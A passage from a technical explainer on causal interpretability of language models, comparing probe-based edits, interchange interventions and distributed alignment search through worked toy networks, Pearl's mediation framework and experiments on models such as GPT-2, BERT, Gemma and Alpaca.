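Even with a well-chosen source, an answer of 19 doesn't by itself show that the network has already added X and Y, because a swap that carried them over as two separate numbers would produce the same answer. In the experiments on GPT-2, which swapped learned subspaces, the hypothesis X + Y + Z had perfect IIA at all 12 layers. That can't mean the first layer had already computed the total, since X, Y and Z each still had high IIA separately through layer 4. The hypothesis predicts only that the network will give the source's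 answer, and any swap that carries over everything relevant will produce that answer. Between layers 4 and 11, X + Y fitted better than the other two partial sums, but still imperfectly.

Multiple-choice questions raise the same issue. A network might represent the correct answer by its place in the list or by its letter. Suppose the correct choice is fourth in the base and second in the source, and both lists use the letters A to D. Swapping in either the place or the letter would then produce "B". Mueller and colleagues therefore also change the letters in the source. If the source's second choice has the letter Q, swapping in the place should still produce "B", the second letter in the base, but swapping in the letter should produce "Q".

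Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, used this kind of design to separate a model's answer from the word it uses to express it. Their prompts contained worked examples followed by a new problem. The source examples used the labels "true" and "false", and the base examples used "cat" and "dog" for the same two answers. The new problems also differed, and the researchers picked pairs in which the model answered "dog" to the base and "true" to the source. They then swapped the whole hidden state of the last token, one layer at a time.

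In Google's Gemma-7B, swaps in layers 1 to 17 mostly left the answer as "dog". After swaps in layers 18 to 20, the model usually answered "cat", which is the source prompt's answer expressed in the base prompt's labels. From layer 21 on, swaps increasingly made it answer "true". The middle layers thus seem to hold an answer that the model has not yet converted into a specific label. If both prompts had used the same labels, the researchers could not have distinguished this stage from the later one.

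### Differences beyond the property

A whole-vector swap carries over everything that differs between the two inputs at the site, so how well a minimal pair isolates a property depends on how closely the inputs match in other respects. "Nurse" and "man" differ in gender, but also in that only "nurse" is a profession, and the swaps from "man" into "nurse" carried over both differences. Comparing "he" with "she" makes gender the more likely explanation but doesn't rule out profession. "She" and "he" are a closer match as inputs, but even "author" and "authors" differ in spelling and frequency as well as number.

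One check is to use a source that has the same value of the property but differs in some other way. If the subject's number is what matters, swapping activations from "The teacher near the senators" into "The author near the senators" should leave the verb singular. The 2020 study swapped activations between all pairs of examples, which included many checks of this kind.

Researchers often build their pairs from sentence templates, filling fixed slots with matched words. Vig and colleagues made 2,873 prompts from 17 templates and 169 professions. Templates give close control but cover only a few sentence structures. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) starts from existing Spanish sentences instead. Its algorithm changes the gender or number of a noun, then uses the sentence's grammatical tree to find the words that must agree with it. "El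 programador talentoso escribió el código" (the talented programmer wrote the code) becomes "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". The article and adjective change to agree with "programadora", while "el código" stays the same.

These pairs are more varied but less reliable. A native speaker judged 73 of 100 sampled results correct. Some of the correct ones are odd, such as a sentence in which a man gives birth to six babies. This oddness is useful because it breaks the usual link between a noun's gender and the rest of the sentence. When Amini and colleagues tested ordinary gender probes on hidden states that summarise a whole sentence, accuracy fell from over 90% on the original sentences to around 60% once they added the altered ones. The probes had apparently relied partly on context that tends to accompany each gender.

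For each kind of pair, the researchers computed the average difference between a noun's hidden states in the two versions of a sentence. The estimates from two collections of natural text were very similar, while the estimate from templates pointed in a rather different direction. This suggests that results from templates may not hold for ordinary text. But the templates were machine translations from English, to which the researchers had added "handsome" or "pretty" to force the intended gender, and some of the discrepancy may come from those words.

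Most of this work changes the input and measures the effect on hidden states, so it doesn't show whether later layers use the difference. One experiment tested this by adding the average difference between paired sentences to the hidden state of a masked word. For articles, this removed about 86% of the gap between the model's predictions for the original sentence and for its counterpart of the other gender. It removed about 70% when the pairs differed in number. Average differences between unpaired masculine and feminine sentences, or singular and plural ones, worked about as well, so careful pairing seems to matter less for changing predictions than for judging what a probe has learned.

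### Properties without a clean pair

Some properties have no minimal pair. The Spanish word "puente" (bridge) is always masculine, so nobody can change its gender without changing the noun. This violates the condition statisticians call *positivity*, which requires every value of the property to be possible in every context under study. Amini and colleagues therefore studied gender only in animate nouns, most of which have a masculine and a feminine form, so their results for gender apply only to such nouns.

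Another option is to use many imperfect sources. In "Cada puente está" (each bridge is), "cada" has the same form for both genders, and the next word is an adjective such as "roto" or "rota" (broken). A researcher could swap in the hidden states of various feminine nouns and, as a control, those of masculine nouns other than "puente". If the feminine sources consistently produce "rota" and the masculine ones leave "roto" in place, the meaning of any particular noun is unlikely to explain the result. Properties that always accompany gender would still be confounded with it.

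A probe counterfactual needs no source input, but Amini and colleagues warn that it is often impossible to ensure that such an edit changes only the intended property. A third option is to keep the source input but swap in only part of its hidden state, such as a learned subspace, so that differences outside that part are not copied.

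## Which causal claims each intervention supports

A researcher can use a probe to select part of a hidden state, then replace only that part with the value it takes on another real input. The usual contrast between probe counterfactuals and interchange interventions therefore combines two separate choices: which part of the hidden state to change and where to get the new value.

| Part that changes | New value is a set target | New value comes from a source input |
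|---|---|---|
| A probe's subspace | AlterRep, gradient edits through a linear probe | Swap along a probe's direction |
| A subspace learned from outputs | Representation fine-tuning | Distributed alignment search |
| The whole vector | Mean ablation | Whole-vector interchange intervention |

Mean ablation replaces a hidden state with its average over many texts, so every input gets the same vector. Representation fine-tuning trains small adapters that change a few hidden states to steer the network, and this training determines both the subspace they edit and the value they put there. Distributed alignment search also learns its subspace from outputs, but it takes the value from the network's run on a source input.

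Geiger and colleagues show how to swap along a probe's direction. They use the directions the probe reads as new axes, add perpendicular axes for everything else, and swap only the coordinates on the probe's axes. For a single direction w of length 1, this gives

h̃ = h_b + (w · h_s − w · h_b) w

where h_b and h_s are the hidden states on the base and the source.

In Case A, the two-number network reads a and ignores the copy in b. Suppose the probe's direction is (0, 1), which picks out b. Swapping along this direction from the plural source (1, 3) into the singular base (−1, −3) gives (−1, 3), and the network still answers "singular". AlterRep produced the same state with this probe, so taking the value from a real input doesn't help if the probe's direction picks out a part the network ignores.

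### From a probe edit to a claim about use

Ravfogel and colleagues made their prediction about relative clauses conditional. If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, and if the method has found how BERT encodes them, the edits should change the verb in a particular way. For subject number, the full argument is:

1. The edited subspace contains the encoding of number that later layers read.
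2. It contains little else that affects the output.
3. Later layers treat the inserted value as they treat the value that plural subjects produce.
4. The output changes as a switch to plural predicts.
5. Therefore, the network uses number.

If the edit works and the subspace contains little besides number, the subspace must contain at least some of the encoding the network uses. A positive result therefore needs evidence that the edit changed little else, but not separate proof that the probe found the encoding. If the edit has no effect, the main question is whether the probe found the encoding at all.

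The main reason to doubt that it did is that nothing in the probe's training refers to the later layers. Tucker and colleagues (2021) distinguish the features of a hidden state that the probe uses from those that the rest of the network uses. These may overlap a lot or not at all. One check is to train a second probe on separate data and see whether it also classifies the edited state as plural. Canby and colleagues call the degree to which it does so *completeness*, and AlterRep scored 1.00, the maximum, in BERT's last layer. But both probes can make the same mistake. In Case A, if the second probe also relied on b, the edit would score as complete even though the network still answered "singular".

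Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, avoid this problem by using the language model's own word probabilities in place of a second probe. They set four criteria for a good subspace:

- Erasure: no information about the property remains outside the subspace.
- Encapsulation: the subspace preserves all the information about the property.
- Containment: the subspace holds nothing else.
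- Stability: the other information survives outside it.

Erasure and encapsulation make the first premise precise, and containment and stability make the second precise. The measure is based on the model's word predictions, so it counts only information that affects them.

The subspace may well contain something besides number, since a probe learns from anything that helps it predict the label. In ordinary sentences, the number of the noun just before the verb can correlate with the number of the subject. Canby and colleagues deliberately left such correlations in the training data for their editing probes, because researchers often can't remove them. They then measured *selectivity*, the degree to which an edit to the subject's number leaves the encoding of the other noun's number intact. AlterRep scored 0.72 out of 1, so its edits did disturb that encoding.

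Researchers can reduce the problem by balancing the training data, as Ravfogel and colleagues did by putting the same words inside and outside relative clauses. They can also check that the edit has no effect where the property shouldn't matter. These precautions only address alternative explanations that someone has thought of, and the selectivity score here covers just one other property.

A probe counterfactual can also change the network's answer by inserting a value that no real input produces. A linear probe classifies every state on one side of its boundary as plural, however far away it is, but later layers may respond differently to distant values. Suppose a hidden state is a single value, 1 for plural inputs and −1 for singular ones, and the network answers "plural" only when the value exceeds 2. The network then answers "singular" to every real input, so it doesn't use grammatical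 number. A probe can still read grammatical number perfectly from this state, and AlterRep with α = 4 turns −1 into 4, which changes the answer to "plural". The obvious remedy is to insert values that plural inputs actually produce. In this example that value is 1, and inserting it leaves the answer as "singular".

Geiger and colleagues make a similar point about *steering*, which means pushing hidden states in some direction to control a network's behaviour. Steering can work through a component that has the same value on every input, even though swapping that component's value between inputs changes nothing. Successful steering therefore shows how to control the network, but not how it normally works.

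This premise is easier to defend when the edit sets a property than when it deletes one. Canby and colleagues note that an edit from singular to plural corresponds to a natural change in the input, such as replacing "boy" with "boys". No English noun lacks number, so it is unclear what state a deletion should produce.

Even if the output changes as predicted, the edit might have caused the change by damaging the hidden state, especially if the test offers only two verbs. Gradient edits may also resemble adversarial attacks, which find tiny changes that make a network give wrong answers. Tucker and colleagues reply that their sentences were ambiguous, so the edits moved the model between two valid readings. For damage to explain the results, it would have to favour plural verbs after edits towards one reading and singular verbs after edits towards the other.

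### From a swap to a claim about mediation

The argument from a swap is shorter:

1. The base and the source differ only in number.
2. The site carries that difference.
3. After the swap, the output follows the source's number.
4. Therefore, the site mediates the effect of number on the output.

An interchange intervention supports the claim that the effect of number passes through a particular site in the network, but it doesn't identify which part of the hidden state encodes number. This argument is weakest in its choice of input pair, whereas the probe argument is weakest in its choice of subspace.

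Even closely matched inputs usually differ in more than one way, and the choice of contrast can change which sites seem to matter. In the gender experiments of Vig and colleagues, swaps from "man" or "woman" had their strongest effects in the word vectors and the first layer. When the researchers used "person" as the source and measured the probability of "they", the effects in the medium-sized GPT-2 were spread much more evenly across the layers. Changing the word also had a far smaller total effect, an average proportional change of 9.6 compared with 116. A mediation claim therefore applies only to the contrast tested, unless other contrasts give the same result.

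Comparing the site's activations on the two inputs easily shows whether it carries the difference, but a large site may carry everything. Everything the later layers receive passes through a layer's hidden states, so swapping all of them always yields the source's output. Mediation by a whole layer is therefore guaranteed and uninformative. Testing a single position is informative because the effect could have gone through the others. A useful companion test runs the source with the site held at its base value. If the effect of number then vanishes, no other route was strong enough to carry it.

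The output may also follow the source because the network is reacting to conflicting information, since a swap at one position leaves information from the base at the others. Repeating the swap in the opposite direction helps rule this out, as does using a high-level model that predicts an answer neither input would give, such as 19 in the addition task.

### Controlled and natural effects

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of effect that correspond roughly to the two interventions. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which first appeared in 2001, explains them with the drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. A *controlled* effect fixes the aspirin at a dose that the experimenter chooses. A *natural* effect gives each patient the dose they would have taken under a specified treatment. Let x mean treatment, x* no treatment, and Z(x) the aspirin that a patient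 takes when treated. For an outcome Y, the effects are:

controlled direct effect = Y(x, z) − Y(x*, z)

natural direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*)

natural indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*)

To measure the natural indirect effect of a drug through aspirin, the experimenter withholds the drug but gives the patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. A swap measures the same kind of effect in a network. The base input b corresponds to no treatment, the source input s to treatment, and the site S to the aspirin, so the effect is N(b; S ← s) − N(b).

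The controlled and natural effects can differ even for a single patient. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because it keeps aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at a positive dose is not zero. Like the network that needs a value above 2, this patient responds to a combination that the natural comparison never includes.

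In both a probe counterfactual and Pearl's controlled effect, the researcher chooses the value of an intermediate variable. But Pearl's controlled effect compares treated and untreated patients at the same dose, while a probe counterfactual keeps the input fixed and changes the encoding, which corresponds to the dose. It measures how the encoding affects the output, but not how much of the input's effect passes through the encoding. Pearl points out that indirect effects have no controlled version, since holding variables fixed cannot block the direct route.

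A researcher therefore has to combine two findings to conclude from a probe edit that the network uses number. The probe's accuracy shows that the subject's number affects the hidden state, and the edit shows that the hidden state affects the output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that the last event in such a chain may not depend on the first. In his example, taken from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder.

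The network with a threshold of 2 is a similar case. Changing the subject's number moves the hidden state from −1 to 1, and setting the hidden state to 4 changes the answer. But the subject's number never affects the answer, because −1 and 1 are both below the threshold. An interchange intervention inserts the value that the source input produces, so it tests together whether number changes the hidden state and whether that change affects the answer.

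In a network, unlike in medicine, a researcher can compute a natural effect directly. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) explains that no experiment on one patient can measure a natural effect, since nobody can be both treated and untreated. Estimates from groups of patients need further assumptions.

In another respect, mediation is easier to define in medicine. Aspirin comes in doses, but a network has no quantity labeled "plural". Some medical mediators are hard to set, though, and *Defining and estimating causal direct and indirect effects* (2015) covers cases where nobody can set them to specific values. Robins and colleagues prefer to divide the treatment into parts that future trials could test separately, without intervening on the mediator at all. In a network, anyone can set any activation exactly, but many different vectors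 may count as plural, and a probe counterfactual has to use one of them. A whole-vector swap avoids this choice by copying the source's activations without assigning them a meaning.

### Properties that always occur together

Both arguments have a problem when two properties are perfectly correlated. Guerner and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that uses the verb "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Of the verbs it produces, 30% are "walk" and 70% are "goes". Its hidden states have one coordinate for number and another for the lemma (the verb's dictionary form). Deleting the number coordinate leaves all 0.88 bits of information about number, because number can still be inferred from the lemma. Removing that information completely would mean deleting the lemma as well.

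A probe trained on this model could use either coordinate and be right every time. A whole-vector swap between a "goes" context and a "walk" context would change both coordinates. If two explanations have the same causal effect, we can't tell from the intervention which is correct. Davies and Khakzar call this general problem the *Rashomon effect*.

The outputs can still separate the properties if the researcher changes only part of the state. Suppose a state that leads to "goes" receives part of a state that leads to "walk". The model should predict "go" if the inserted part carries only number, "walks" if it carries only the lemma, and "walk" if it carries both. The model was never trained to produce "go" or "walks", so this test assumes that it can combine the number and lemma coordinates in new ways.

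Guerner and colleagues build the same idea into their measure by pairing the value inside a subspace with the remainder of a state from an unrelated context, even if no real input produces that pair. In two real language models, they found a one-dimensional subspace that let them control whether the next verb was singular or plural. The same approach did not work for grammatical gender in French. Separation is therefore possible for at least one property, but can't be assumed for others. If two properties always occur together and have the same effect on every output, neither kind of intervention can distinguish them.

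### Redundant copies

Redundancy matters even if the network reads both copies of a property. Suppose plural inputs give the hidden state (1, 1) and singular inputs give (−1, −1). A researcher swaps only the first number, and the result depends on how the network combines the two:

| Rule for answering "plural" | Plural value into a singular base | Singular value into a plural base |
|---|---|---|
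| Either number is positive | (1, −1), answer changes to "plural" | (−1, 1), answer stays "plural" |
| Both numbers are positive | (1, −1), answer stays "singular" | (−1, 1), answer changes to "singular" |

Under each rule, the test detects the first number's role in only one direction. A probe edit of the first number with α = 1 would produce the same states and the same answers, so the problem comes from changing only one copy. Mueller recommends testing both directions, which would detect the first number's role under either rule. For larger sets of components, he suggests changing several at once. Testing every combination takes too much computation, so researchers usually build the set greedily, adding at each step the component that increases the effect most.

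Some networks have a backup component that acts only when the first one fails. Mueller compares this to two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy's had not. Language models contain attention heads that take over in this way when another head stops working. To find them, a researcher first disables the head that normally performs the function and then tests the others.

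It is less clear how often components act redundantly at the same time. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a large language model. He noted that the effects of several components usually add up, so each component's effect can be measured. The results of Vig and colleagues are consistent with this. They compared the effect of swapping all attention heads together with the sum of the effects of swapping each head alone, and the two differed by 0.7% to 11.3%. Those heads mostly worked independently, at least on sentences about gender and professions.

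Swapping a whole hidden state replaces every copy of the information within it, and training a probe with dropout encourages it to find more of those copies. Neither method affects copies at other positions.

### Unexpected changes in the output

Suppose an edit is meant to make the subject plural, but the most likely next word becomes "and". The later layers respond to the edited state, but the result doesn't show whether the network uses number. The subspace may contain something else, or the inserted value may be one that those layers don't treat as plural.

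The error probability that Ravfogel and colleagues used would miss such a change, because it compares only "is" with "are" and can stay the same while both become unlikely. Tucker and colleagues likewise rescaled the probabilities of a small set of candidate words to add up to 1. They used the raw probabilities for their question-answering model, because the model rarely gave more than 1% to any starting word outside the two expected answers. Reporting the candidates' total probability alongside their ratio would reveal a drop in that total.

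An unexpected answer is often easier to interpret after a swap than after a probe edit, because the swapped value comes from a known input, while a probe edit has no source input. In the addition task, for example, an answer of 12 instead of the predicted 19 suggests that the swap carried over only X.

Effects can also go in the opposite direction to the expected one. Vig and colleagues found that many attention heads reduced the overall effect of changing "she" to "he". Of the three heads with the largest effects, one attended to the person the stereotype suggests, such as the nurse, and another to the person it does not, such as the farmer. A head with a reversed effect still mediates the influence of gender, but averaging over heads could hide its effect.

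### What a null result shows

A probe edit that changes the probe's prediction but not the network's output shows only that this particular edit didn't affect the measured output. Tucker and colleagues still consider this result informative, because the probe may be computing the property from information that the network uses differently or not at all. Concluding that the network doesn't use the property requires evidence that the edit changed every relevant copy of the property and inserted a suitable value. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the layer and position tested, as Hao's results for BERT's top layers showed.

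A null result from a whole-vector swap rules out more than one from a probe counterfactual. The swap replaces everything at the site, whether the network encodes it linearly or not, so the result doesn't depend on what a probe can detect. It shows that the difference at the site was not enough to change the output for this pair of inputs, with the rest of the network in its base state. A null result from a subspace swap is weaker evidence, because the relevant information may lie outside the subspace.

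Even swapping the whole vector can have no effect for uninteresting reasons. In a model that reads from left to right, the word "The" has the same hidden state before "author" as before "authors", so a swap there changes nothing. The effects of two differences at the site may also cancel out. Or the site may matter only in combination with another, as with Pearl's patient. If aspirin alone does nothing for this patient, the natural indirect effect is zero, yet withholding aspirin from the treated patient would prevent recovery. In a network, the equivalent of withholding the aspirin is swapping the base's value into the run on the source.

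A component can also influence another component without visibly affecting the output. Mueller examined how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. Earlier work had traced this ability to a set of features, including one in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence. That work kept only features that affected the output, so its diagram didn't show what activated the layer 3 feature. When Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of the output, he found a chain of features leading to it. Features in the first layers detected individual numbers, later ones detected lists of numbers, and even later ones detected increasing sequences.

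## Distributed alignment search: a learned subspace with values from real inputs

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which subspace of a hidden state to swap between two inputs. It tries swaps, compares the network's answers with those a high-level model predicts, and adjusts the subspace to make them agree. Swapping the whole hidden state instead would copy every difference between the inputs, and swapping along a probe's direction may miss the part that later layers use.

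### Rotate, swap, rotate back

The information about a property may be spread over many neurons, so DAS first changes the coordinates that describe the hidden state. Geiger and colleagues define the procedure for a base input b and a source input s:

1. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer and position to get the hidden states h_b and h_s.
2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix R. Each coordinate of the result measures the state along one direction, which usually mixes many neurons.
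3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the rotated source state.
4. Rotate back with R⁻¹ and run the remaining layers.

As a formula, the edited state is

h̃ = R⁻¹(m ∘ Rh_s + (1 − m) ∘ Rh_b)

Here m is a list with a 1 for every coordinate to swap and a 0 for the others, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. If k is 1, the formula swaps along a single direction w, where w is the first row of R. If m contains only ones, the formula swaps the whole vector.

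R is the alignment map, and it starts out arbitrary. Training adjusts it to minimise

L(R) = Σ CE(N(b; R, s), A(b; V ← s))

The sum runs over pairs of base and source. N(b; R, s) is the network's output after the swap, and A(b; V ← s) is, as before, the answer the high-level model predicts. CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to that answer. With "The author near the senators" as the base and "The authors near the senators" as the source, the answer is "are", and the loss falls as the swap makes "are" more likely. The gradient passes back through the later layers, but training changes only R.

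The rows of R must keep length 1 and stay perpendicular to one another, so that R rotates the space of hidden states without stretching it. If the high-level model has several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates, and one intervention can fill the blocks with values from different source inputs.

Researchers still choose the layer, the position and k, and train a new rotation for each choice. In earlier work, they also had to choose the neurons. Geiger and colleagues estimated that testing every group of 32 neurons in one BERT hidden state would take about 10⁵⁸ seconds, while training DAS took about 18 minutes.

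### Two neurons rotated by 20 degrees

The two-neuron network that reports whether two inputs are both true comes from the same paper. Its weights, 0.94 and 0.34, are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so they rotate the input (x₁, x₂) by 20 degrees to give the hidden neurons h₁ and h₂. Rotating the hidden state by −20 degrees undoes this:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂

On the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), swapping h₁ left the sum of the neurons below the threshold of 1.8, although the algorithm predicts "true". Swapping y₁ raises the sum above it:

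| Swapped coordinate | Base | Source | Neurons after the swap | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (−0.34, 0.94) | (0.60, 1.28) | (0.60, 0.94) | 1.54 | "false" |
| y₁ | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | "true" |

In the second row, the swap turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), and rotating back gives the neuron values.

Of the 16 possible pairs, this is the only one on which swapping h₁ gives the wrong answer. The IIA of h₁ is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94, even though h₁ mixes the two inputs. A researcher who tested a few random pairs could easily miss the problem.

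### What DAS shares with probes and with swaps

Like a probe, DAS fits a subspace to labelled examples. A probe for subject number learns from hidden states labelled "plural" or "singular", whereas DAS learns from pairs of inputs, each labelled with the answer that the network should give after the swap. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) say that researchers fit a probe to the states and DAS to the effect of the intervention.

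Like an interchange intervention, DAS inserts values that the network computed on a real input, so researchers don't have to choose how far along a direction "plural" lies. In AlterRep, they make that choice by setting the strength α. However, DAS combines the inserted values with the rest of a representation from another input, and the network may never produce that combination on its own.

Training DAS on the effect of its interventions helps it avoid directions that the network ignores. In Case A of the two-number network, a probe may use the unused copy b. With DAS, intervening on b would give a high loss whenever the base and source differ in number, so training would move the learned direction towards a.

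DAS can also avoid transferring other differences between the inputs, if the training pairs require it. If every training pair differed in both gender and profession, like "nurse" and "man", DAS could use either difference. Adding pairs that differ only in profession, with the base input's original answer as the label, would penalise a subspace that carries profession.

The main drawback of DAS is that a successful swap is no longer independent evidence. Unlike a probe, DAS is trained on the network's outputs to produce the change that the researcher then observes. Researchers therefore need to test its results on new inputs, preferably of a different kind from the training inputs.

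In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) trained DAS with one vocabulary and tested it on sentences with an entirely different one. Their inputs included pairs like "The man knows who the teacher liked" and "The man knows that the teacher liked", where only the first is a complete sentence. The DAS results fluctuated considerably, while those of ordinary activation patching, which requires no training, stayed consistent. The learned subspaces had apparently adapted in part to particular words or sentence patterns.

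### The direction that training prefers

Case A also shows that DAS need not learn the direction the network reads. Suppose DAS learns one direction at an angle φ from the a axis. The plural state (1, 3) minus the singular state (−1, −3) is (2, 6), so a swap from plural into singular changes a by

cos φ (2 cos φ + 6 sin φ) = 1 + cos 2φ + 3 sin 2φ

This is largest when tan 2φ = 3, so φ is about 36 degrees. At that angle, a rises by 1 + √10, or about 4.16, and b rises by 3.

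| Direction swapped | Angle from the a axis | State after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The a axis, which the network reads | 0° | (1, −3) |
| The direction that raises a most | about 36° | (3.16, 0) |
| The difference between plural and singular states, (1, 3) | about 72° | (1, 3) |
| The b axis | 90° | (−1, 3) |

A probe based on the difference between the two classes would use the 72-degree direction. The 36-degree direction lies halfway between the 72-degree direction and the a axis. A swap along the 36-degree direction adds part of the large difference in b to a, so a reaches 3.16, although it never exceeds 1 for real inputs.

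IIA cannot single out this direction, because every direction from about −9 to 81 degrees gives the right answer for swaps both ways and so has an IIA of 1. Cross-entropy, however, is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability. If the network gave "plural" a probability of σ(a), the loss for this swap would be about 0.31 at 0 or 72 degrees and 0.04 at 36 degrees. Training would therefore move the learned direction towards 36 degrees, although the network uses only a.

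Tanyel and Ayvaz proved a general version of this result. It holds to first order, meaning that it treats the later layers as linear over the range of the swap. For a single pair of inputs, the direction with the largest effect lies halfway between the direction to which the output responds and the direction in which the two states differ. If the angle between those two is θ and less than 90 degrees, then

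largest effect / effect of the whole-vector swap = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

Swapping along either of the two original directions has the same effect as the whole-vector swap. In Case A, θ is about 72 degrees and the ratio is 2.08. This matches the rise in a, which is 4.16 compared with 2 for the whole-vector swap.

Tanyel and Ayvaz then measured the effect in 14 language models, using the last hidden state before the output. Swapping the whole vector there has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input, so any larger effect must come from the choice of subspace. One-dimensional DAS trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than the whole-vector swap in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Each model's median effect, measured in log odds, was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole-vector effect. When they instead trained DAS from the same starting points to match the whole-vector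 effect, using a squared error, the median result was within 3% of it.

The excess therefore comes mostly from the loss. A DAS subspace can move the output further than another subspace, or than the whole vector, without isolating the property any better. Comparing accuracies often hides the excess, because DAS cannot score higher than a whole-vector swap that gets every pair right.

### Equality of equalities

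Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small network with a task from research on reasoning in people and animals. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the network reports whether the two pairs have the same relation:

(w = x) = (y = z)

(A, A, B, B) is true because both pairs match, and (A, B, C, D) is true because neither pair does. (A, B, C, C) is false because only one pair matches. Each object is a random vector, and the three-layer network solved the task perfectly on vectors it had not seen in training.

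The obvious algorithm works out whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the two results. Other algorithms also solve the task, so the researchers tested three high-level models. The scores below are for the first layer:

| Variables in the high-level model | Best IIA with DAS | Best IIA from searching groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| The first equality only | 0.99 | 0.64 |
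| The identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Guessing gives an IIA of about 0.5. The search covered only groups of adjacent neurons, so 0.60 is a low estimate of the IIA that groups of neurons can reach. When the researchers replaced the learned rotation with the closest one that keeps neurons separate, IIA was 0.73, still far from 1.00, so the network's encoding of the two equalities is spread across neurons.

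The perfect score came from a layer of 16 neurons in which each variable had eight dimensions, so the two subspaces together filled the layer. With two dimensions each, IIA was already 0.97. In the second layer the best score for both equalities was 0.67, and in the third it was close to chance. Each figure is the best of three training runs, measured on the training pairs.

The subspace for w = x might contain the objects themselves rather than the result of comparing them. To check, the researchers froze the first rotation and trained a second one inside that subspace, looking for the identity of w in half of its dimensions. IIA was about 0.51, so the network seems to store whether the objects match but not which objects they are, at least in a form that a rotation can separate.

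### An entailment variable that split into two words

The second experiment returned to the language-inference task in which two sentences differ in one word and may contain "not". Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT until it solved the task perfectly. They then looked for two variables in the hidden state of a special token at the start of the text, which BERT uses to make its classification. One was whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second, as "flowers" entails "plants". The other was whether the sentences contain a negation.

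In layer 9, with 256 dimensions for each variable, IIA was 1.00. The closest alignment that kept neurons separate scored about 0.5. This looked like a large improvement over the earlier study, in which seven million whole-vector swaps had supported the same algorithm only for small groups of examples.

When the researchers trained a second rotation inside the entailment subspace, they could swap the identity of a word separately, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the subspace was a "data structure" containing representations of both words, rather than a single yes-or-no value. They had found nothing with the same test in the equality network, so a second rotation does not always succeed. However, the word scores are training scores from the best of three runs, and the output has only two possible values.

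IIA for entailment couldn't reveal this because both accounts predict the same answers. Suppose the base compares "mammal" with "animal" and the source compares "poodle" with "dog", both without negation. The first word entails the second in both inputs, so swapping the whole subspace should leave the answer unchanged, whether the swap transfers the relation or both words. If the source compared "dog" with "poodle" instead, the answer should change under both accounts.

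The accounts predict different results only when a swap transfers just one of the words. Taking "dog" from the first source and keeping "mammal" from the base gives a new pair, and being a mammal does not entail being a dog. The answer should therefore change if the subspace holds both words, but swapping any part of the subspace should have no effect if it holds only the relation, which is the same in both inputs. The first high-level model has no variable for a single word, so its tests never include such a swap.

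Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, where they asked Llama-3.1-8B calendar questions such as what month is six months after August. DAS found an eight-dimensional subspace after layer 18 that controlled the month in the answer with an IIA near 100%. The subspace could hold the answer, February, but it could equally hold the sum 14 (August is month 8, plus 6), which later layers convert to February. Swapping the subspace between calendar questions and checking only the month in the answer cannot distinguish these possibilities.

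Feucht and colleagues distinguished the two by swapping activations between tasks. Activations from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer a calendar question with "February" about as often as it answers such questions correctly without a swap. Conversely, activations from the August question made it complete an addition problem with 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of such swaps gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large. Questions with the sums 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but their activations produced different numbers. The swaps show that the model had computed a sum at the layer where DAS had apparently found a month, but not that the month subspace alone carries the sum, because they used the combined subspaces of both tasks.

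### Boundless DAS and a price range

The original method requires a separate search over k, the number of dimensions to swap. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k along with the rotation. It lets the entries of m take values between 0 and 1. For a variable whose block lies between the boundaries b₁ and b₂, coordinate i gets the weight

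m_i = σ((i − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − i)/β)

The weight is close to 1 well inside the block and close to 0 well outside it. At first β is large and the edges are gradual, so small changes to a boundary affect the loss and gradient descent can move the boundary. During training β shrinks and the edges sharpen. For evaluation, the researchers round every weight to 0 or 1.

They applied the method to Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to answer "Yes" if the amount was in the range and "No" otherwise. It was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four hypotheses about the variables it uses:

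| What the variables hold | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount exceeds the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it exceeds the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Both limits of the range | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

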